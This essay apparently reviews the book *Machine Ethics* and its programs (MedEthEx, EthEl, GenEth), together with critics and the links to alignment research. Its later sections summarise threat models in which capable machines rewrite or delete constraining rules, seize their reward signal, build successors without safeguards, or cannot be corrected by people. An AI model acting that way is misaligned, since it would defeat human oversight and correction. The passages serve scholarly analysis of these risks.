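The Andersons used the same principle in EthEl, a system for the care of elderly people, and programmed it into a humanoid robot called Nao. A doctor tells the robot when a dose is due, how much good it should do, how much harm could come of missing it, and how long the harm or loss of benefit would take to occur. The robot updates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding becomes preferable to keeping quiet, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

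### How far the rule reaches

Getting 14 unseen cases right is less impressive than it sounds, given some simple arithmetic that the Andersons don't report. In this dilemma, trying again always scores 0, 1 or 2 for harm, and accepting scores the negative of that number. Benefit works the same way. The only other variable is whether the decision is fully autonomous, so the 18 cases are the 3 × 3 × 2 possible combinations.

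Most of the unseen cases are also easier versions of the training cases. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should certainly accept one with milder consequences. That settles eight cases, and the same reasoning from cases 2 and 3 settles four more. Only two needed a real generalisation. In both, the refusal isn't fully autonomous and risks harm, but the patient loses no benefit. The program correctly inferred that the harm was reason enough to try again.

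In all 18 cases, the treatment itself is harmless, so preventing harm and benefiting the patient never conflict. But many real treatments are risky. Suppose a patient refuses an operation that would probably improve his life a great deal but also do him severe harm, and that his refusal isn't fully autonomous. Trying again scores −2, +2, −1 and accepting scores +2, −2, +1, so the differences are −4, 4, −2. Under the fourth clause, trying again is preferable, because the benefit is large enough. If we subtract the other way round, the differences are 4, −4, 2, and accepting is preferable under the third clause, because it prevents harm, so each action is preferable to the other.

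Anderson and colleagues chose logical clauses partly because a program can check them for consistency across all cases, but these four are inconsistent. The Andersons accept that some clauses go beyond the evidence, and they expect to correct them when new cases reveal mistakes. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice each mistake, and ethicists have to agree on how to correct it. The Andersons also go too far when they say the rule supports Ross's view that harm matters more than lost benefit. Under the rule, it takes less harm than lost benefit to justify trying again, but the two don't conflict in any of the training cases.

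### Learning the duties as well

The designers of MedEthEx chose its three duties and the range of scores. In chapter 27, Anderson and Anderson propose that the machine learn these too, through a dialogue with ethicists. It would begin by assuming only that at least one duty exists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that works this way.

One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver. The ethicist says it should take over from a driver who is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. If GenEth has recorded only speed, the two cases may look identical but have opposite answers. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must either name another feature, such as harm to the passenger, or use a finer scale. From six driving cases, GenEth built up five features and a rule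 with five clauses.

This rule contradicts itself too. Under it, one action is preferable to another if it is better at keeping the car in its lane or better at preventing imminent harm to people. So if a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, the car should both take over and leave her alone. The Andersons say that six cases can't cover everything and that more would refine the rule, but swerving to avoid someone is an ordinary situation.

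They tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 questions from four domains, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. The program never gave an answer that a majority opposed. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about whether to try again with a patient who refuses treatment, even though the Andersons had started with medical ethics partly because ethicists agree more there.

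### Relying on ethicists

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think it is a mistake to train machines on ethicists' intuitions. An intuition isn't an argument, and experiments show that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else, but their evidence is indirect. As they acknowledge, the review they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. The Andersons reply in chapter 27 that expertise comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had tested whether rewording the cases changed the answers of ethicists outside the project.

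The method also has nothing to learn from when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such cases, a rule they have repeated for years, including in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015). They also hope that scoring a disputed case will show exactly what the dispute is about, and perhaps resolve it. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding. A robot that doesn't report a refused pill, for example, has still made a choice.

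The Andersons have since relaxed their rule. In the 2021 interview (Anderson and colleagues), Susan Anderson says that she and Michael had until recently opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but that she now sees driverless cars as different. Everyone agrees that we should cause the least harm, and she expects driverless cars to kill fewer people than human drivers do. If the public won't accept the cars otherwise, she would let each society vote on what the cars should do when someone may die, and adopt the majority's view. She argues that humans would still be making the decisions, because they would have given the cars their rules. But people give every programmed machine its rules, so by this reasoning the original restriction wouldn't exclude any of them. She also replaces the ethicists with a vote in the kind of case where they can't agree.

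Hooker and Kim's last objection is to how the Andersons score autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. If only one shareholder gains, −2 is enough. It makes no sense for the score for violating her autonomy to depend on the number of shareholders.

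MedEthEx doesn't add up scores, so it avoids this objection, which would be fatal to a program that did. Under its first clause, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case, whatever the harm or benefit on the other side. The problem arises earlier, when the duties are scored. Anderson and colleagues include the number of people affected in the score for each duty, so someone has to decide how ten thousand small gains fit on a scale that stops at 2. Hooker and Kim also deny that telling a supervisor about a refused pill violates the patient's autonomy, since it doesn't stop him from doing anything he plans to do. The Andersons score it as a violation, and their program can't settle the disagreement because the ethicist enters the score before any learning starts.

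### Four other designs

Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues have people choose the code of ethics and require the machine to prove that it is following the code. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that engineers translate the code into deontic logic and add facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital. The robot may act only if there is a proof that the action is permissible, and if the logic can't settle a question, a person is consulted. They point out that a robot can pass every test and still fail in use. But a proof depends on its premises, so a robot with a bad code, or one that mistakes a living patient for a dead one, could do terrible things and prove that each was permissible. Their chapter in the book, *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory* (2011),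 offers an approach rather than final results. Later, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalised a principle about when people may do something that has both good and bad effects. MedEthEx contradicts itself in cases of this sort.

Thomas Powers considers whether a machine could apply Kant's test of whether everyone could act on your maxim, or personal rule. He looks at using deontic logic and default logic, which handles rules with exceptions. A maxim of lying whenever it is convenient fails the test, because if everyone followed it, nobody would believe the lies. But to reach that result, the machine needs information about how people react to liars. The result also depends on the maxim's wording. Hooker and Kim, who propose a similar test, describe an ambulance driver who uses his siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with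 his boss. A maxim of using the siren whenever it is important to be on time fails, because the city would crack down if every driver did it. A maxim that includes the boss and the traffic passes, because the situation is so rare. Hooker and Kim therefore insist on the most general maxim that fits the driver's real reasons, but they leave a human to identify it.

Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable, using cases of killing and letting die with different motives and consequences. Nobody has to score duties, and the network might pick up distinctions that ethicists make but have never put into words. However, it can't cite a principle for its judgments, which the editors require, and it is hard to correct. An engineer who finds a mistake in MedEthEx can see which clause caused it, but with a neural network she may have to add more cases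 and retrain it without knowing whether that will fix the mistake. Guarini himself argues that people seem to need principles when they revise their moral beliefs, for example to identify the relevant difference between two similar cases.

Bruce McLaren's program takes a new dilemma in professional engineering ethics and retrieves past cases and principles that seem relevant. An engineer whose client wants to keep a safety fault quiet might get earlier cases about confidentiality and public safety, along with the principles that applied to them. The cases include detail that three numbers would leave out, and the engineer can read them and judge whether they are really similar to hers. McLaren intends the program to leave the decision to her, so it would be little use to a robot that has to act while alone with a patient.

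## Reception and the link to value alignment

Cory Siler wrote a two-page review of *Machine Ethics* for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. Siler called the book "a thought-provoking introduction to the field of machine ethics" and recommended it to students and researchers outside the field who wanted to broaden their interests. Cambridge University Press uses these words to advertise the book, so other parts of the review are probably more critical.

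The publisher also counts 251 works that cite the book. This probably understates how many people have used its contents, because many of the chapters first appeared elsewhere and scholars often cite the earlier versions. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm discuss proposals by Powers, McLaren and Guarini and quote Moor, but cite the 2006 special issue each time. They cite the book itself for the editors' general introduction and for one of J. Storrs Hall's chapters.

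Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote about value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, mainly in machines far more capable than a robot that dispenses pills. A few of the book's contributors were also interested in such machines.

### Machines better than people

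Hall's first chapter, *Ethics for Machines* (2011), reprints his web essay of 2000, apparently with little updating, since its reference list still describes a paper from 2000 as forthcoming. In the original, Hall (2000) thinks people are born with an instinct for learning moral codes, much as they are born ready to learn a grammar. A code makes people act against their own interests and even their common sense. Groups with useful codes grew, conquered their neighbours or attracted imitators, so the codes evolved. Hall concludes that "the codes are smarter than the people are", because they deal with long-term effects that nobody understood. He therefore distrusts plans to replace a traditional code with a calculation of what is best for society, and says that when people revise their morals, they first make them more convenient.

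Hall concludes that we can't protect ourselves by programming clever machines to treat humans as a special case, because they will find the loopholes or rewrite the instruction. They need an ethics that is as valuable to them as it is to us. He also concludes that we shouldn't wait for machines to develop consciences by themselves. He expects that they eventually would, but only after many societies of machines had destroyed themselves by fighting. If we built powerful machines without consciences, he warns, we would be building "superhuman sociopaths". He thinks that if we can build machines that are morally better than we are, we have a duty to do it, since they would take better care of everything we value.

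Hall's second chapter is about machines that improve themselves, which raises the question of whether a conscience would survive the improvements. In his talk *Ethics for Machines*, Hall says it probably would. He believes evolution conserves certain moral traits, so an AI that starts with them should pass them on even as its other motives change beyond recognition. He thinks it reasonable to expect that within fifty years AIs will be almost the only really moral creatures, and that we will learn our morals from them.

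Hall's own theory gives us reason to worry about how robots would treat us. If evolution favours codes that make a society strong, it need not favour codes that are kind to weaker outsiders. Hall mentions that slavery was historically common, and the societies that practised it had moral codes. Robots could be honest and generous among themselves and still treat us badly. Peter Voss made a related complaint soon after the essay appeared online. According to the Foresight Institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, he objected that Hall never justified making the group's dynamism the goal of morality.

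Muehlhauser and Helm also attack Hall's argument, in his book *Beyond AI*, that intelligent machines might be more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They reply that this correlation may depend on how human brains and societies work, and that a machine's intelligence is only its ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. A machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would not become modest or honest by getting better at making them. This is a good reply to the argument from IQ, but it doesn't refute Hall's proposal to give machines a conscience on purpose.

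Eric Dietrich ends the book with a proposal to build machines that are better than humans. Susan Anderson has some sympathy with this. In the 2021 interview (Anderson and colleagues), she says that AI researchers are too keen to reproduce human thinking and values: "We are not ideal beings!" She hopes that ethical machines will show people how to behave.

### Ethics in the rewards

Bill Hibbard's rejected paper for the 2005 symposium was also about superhuman machines. His *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* points out that every symposium paper about implementing ethics used logic, except Guarini's, which used a neural network. Nobody had considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and learns to choose those that bring more numerical reward.

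Hibbard thinks that minds learn from rewards, and that as they learn they build a model of the world, which they use to work out which of their actions earned those rewards. He worries that this learned model may override any ethical rules that engineers have written in logic, so he would put the ethics into the rewards.

The rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), proposes rewarding machines for human happiness, as people express it. Happiness here means long-term satisfaction with life, so the machine must give the future a lot of weight. Suppose an action would give someone 10 points of happiness today and take away 1 point a year for the next 20 years. A machine that halves the value of each successive year counts the future loss as about 1 point and goes ahead, for a net gain of about 9. A machine that counts every year equally calculates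 a net loss of 10 and does not act.

Hibbard also wants machines to give priority to the least happy people, so that a majority can't oppress a minority. A machine might then improve its results by letting the most miserable people die, so he suggests continuing to count the dead, at the lowest possible level of happiness. Taken strictly, this defeats the rule, because after the first death the least happy person is always someone the machine can't help, and nothing it does for the living changes the score. Hibbard sees that living people whom nobody can console would cause the same problem. He says that machines should avoid it, and hopes that a superintelligence could console anyone.

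Critics had already told Hibbard that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. He finds this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at recognising people and their happiness. He may be right, but the machine could know that a doll isn't a person and still make dolls if making them earned it reward. Muehlhauser and Helm also warn that a machine that learns from rewards may take control of the reward signal and give itself high scores. They prefer goals that assign values to states of the world, and one of the two papers they cite for this idea is a later one by Hibbard.

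Even so, Hibbard had noticed a real gap in the editors' programs. They learn a principle that only ranks actions and has no connection with any other goals a more general machine might learn. Hibbard also thought the choice of values was too important to leave to designers. He called for a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, and for international treaties.

### Is machine ethics the wrong approach?

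Other critics thought machine ethics depended on the machines being fairly weak. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) say people in the field typically imagine machines that are more autonomous than existing ones but less autonomous than humans, and which people develop gradually within human society. They accept that this describes the near future well, but say the assumptions need not hold for machines as capable as people or more so.

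The editors expect that when one of their principles leads to a mistake, someone will notice and an ethicist will supply another case to correct the principle. This works for a care robot, which a nurse can switch off, but people might never be able to correct a machine that could outwit them.

Yampolskiy rejects the whole project in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, calling machine ethics "a wrong approach" in the subtitle. He thinks it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights, and challenges researchers to develop systems that can prove they are safe even when they repeatedly improve themselves. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) also reject attempts to limit the harm that AIs do by constraining their behaviour, and recommend machines that maximise what humans value.

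The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Bringsjord and his colleagues already wanted a robot to prove that each of its actions was permissible, although they did not extend this to machines that rewrite themselves. A proof of safety also requires a definition of "safe". If a patient refuses his heart tablets, somebody has to decide whether a safe machine would protect his health or respect his wishes. The same problem arises if machines are to maximise what humans value, because people value both their health and having their wishes respected. In later writing, Yampolskiy asks only that scientific work on safety supplement the philosophical discussion, which is much easier to accept.

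Muehlhauser and Helm don't want to abandon machine ethics, but they think existing versions would be disastrous in a powerful enough machine. They ask us to imagine an enormously powerful genie with no common sense, which will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it the Golem Genie because it does exactly what it is told.

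If we told the genie to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience. If we told it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If we told it to satisfy our desires, it might rewire our brains so that we only wanted to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm don't think rules would help. If engineers added a rule that conflicted with the machine's goals, the machine would treat it as an obstacle, and could delete it or build another machine without it. If they made the rule one of the goals, they would have to define its terms. A rule against harming humans, for example, would require a definition of "harm", and a definition based on pain would run into the same problems as pleasure.

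Muehlhauser and Helm also object to learning from cases, which Guarini and McLaren propose. A machine may learn the wrong lesson from its examples, as in an often-repeated story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well on new pictures from the same set but failed on later ones. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so it had learned to recognise shadows. The editors' programs are less vulnerable to this mistake, because an ethicist chooses the features and anyone can read the resulting rule. But ethicists may be guessing when they name the feature behind a moral judgement. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes secretly handed over the photograph the man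 had not chosen and asked him to explain his choice. Very few men noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

Muehlhauser and Helm say they don't have space to test every theory, including Ross's duties, and invite readers to do it themselves. The editors' medical principle does poorly on this test, because a very powerful machine wouldn't be limited to trying again or accepting a patient's refusal. It could alter the patient's brain so that he never refused. Whether the principle forbids this depends on how an ethicist scores it for autonomy, and she can't score an action she hasn't thought of.

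They suggest instead giving machines the values we would have if we knew more and had thought harder. Someone who wants cake but wishes she didn't might lose the desire on reflection. They hope that reflection would make our values simpler and more consistent, and bring different people's values closer together. They call the result a reflective equilibrium, the idea from Rawls that also guided the Andersons. But they admit that nobody knows how to carry out the reflection, whose values to start from, or how far the results would agree, so their alternative is less convincing than their objections.

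### The editors ten years later

In the 2021 interview, the editors answer several of these points. The interviewers raise the problem of making machines understand and adopt human values, which some writers on advanced AI call the "value loading problem". They ask whether loading our values into machines would violate the machines' autonomy. Susan Anderson says we needn't worry about that until machines are full ethical agents, with something like human consciousness and free will. She objects instead to loading all our values, since people often behave unethically. She would generally have ethicists who know the domain decide which values to leave out.

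Michael Anderson says that he and Susan deliberately focused on immediate, practical problems rather than superintelligence, because people already thought of machine ethics as science fiction. He isn't sure that superintelligence will become a reality. But he says that if it does, and we have given little thought to how we want such machines to treat us, we will probably have little say in how they treat us. This comes close to conceding the critics' main point, although he doesn't propose a method for dealing with the problem.

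Susan Anderson still expects machines to work in particular domains "for the foreseeable future". Each domain would have a limited number of ethically relevant features, so a machine could learn a principle for it from selected dilemmas. The machine wouldn't need to recognise when a situation involved ethics, because the principle would govern everything it did, however trivial.

The editors are also pessimistic about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data. They say such systems are black boxes that learn from unvetted data, so it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that they will behave ethically. Without that guarantee, the editors think people are unlikely to accept the systems. Michael Anderson adds that deep learning has little to offer ethics because it needs a great deal of data and very little ethical data is available.

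The Andersons were right that it is hard to guarantee a machine will behave ethically, but wrong that people would insist on a guarantee. People widely use language models, which are built with deep learning, without one. Cases scored by an ethicist are scarce, as they said, but language models learn from ordinary text, which includes an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong. Their assumption that each machine would work in a limited domain has held up least well. A person can ask the same chatbot about a patient who refuses a tablet, a tax return and a quarrel with her sister, and nobody could list all the relevant duties in advance.

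### Influence and resemblance

Ideas in machine ethics often resemble later work on alignment, but it is harder to show that one led to the other. The clearest evidence is in citations. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the editors' warning that there can be no vagueness in programming a machine. They also conclude that a machine's goals must be explicit if it is to be safe, and cite a paper from the 2005 symposium in support. Moor, who wrote the book's first chapter, co-edited the volume in which their paper appeared. Hooker and Kim developed their views partly by criticising the editors' reliance on intuition. Both pairs of authors used machine ethics mainly as a source of proposals to argue against.

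The two groups also met early on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, published a paper on the ethics of advanced AI in a 2003 collection co-edited by Iva Smit, who also co-wrote the fourth chapter of the Andersons' book. A later anthology, *Machine ethics and robot ethics*, reprints Bostrom's paper alongside an early article on artificial moral agents that Colin Allen co-wrote. Some of alignment's central ideas are older than the Andersons' book, so the field did not simply grow out of it.

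Other similarities may be coincidences. Developers often train language models with rewards based on people's ratings of their answers, which is closer to Hibbard's proposal than to anything the editors built. But his paper wasn't in the symposium or the book, and reinforcement learning already had a long history. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed in 2005 that a machine could learn ethics from what large numbers of people write on the web. Muehlhauser and Helm report that in 1982 the mathematician I. J. Good had imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it work out general theories. Language models are trained partly on such material, although their developers were trying to predict text, not carry out Good's plan.

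Written constitutions for language models, such as Anthropic's for Claude, seem closest to what the editors wanted, because they state in ordinary language how a machine should behave. But the editors wanted a principle that determines what the machine does. An engineer can trace a decision by MedEthEx to one of four clauses and change that clause. A constitution influences a language model through training, which adjusts the billions of numbers that the model's behaviour depends on. If the model gives bad advice about a refused tablet, its developers may not find the cause by rereading the constitution. The model can cite a principle to justify its answer, as Susan Anderson requires, but that principle may not be the reason it gave the answer.
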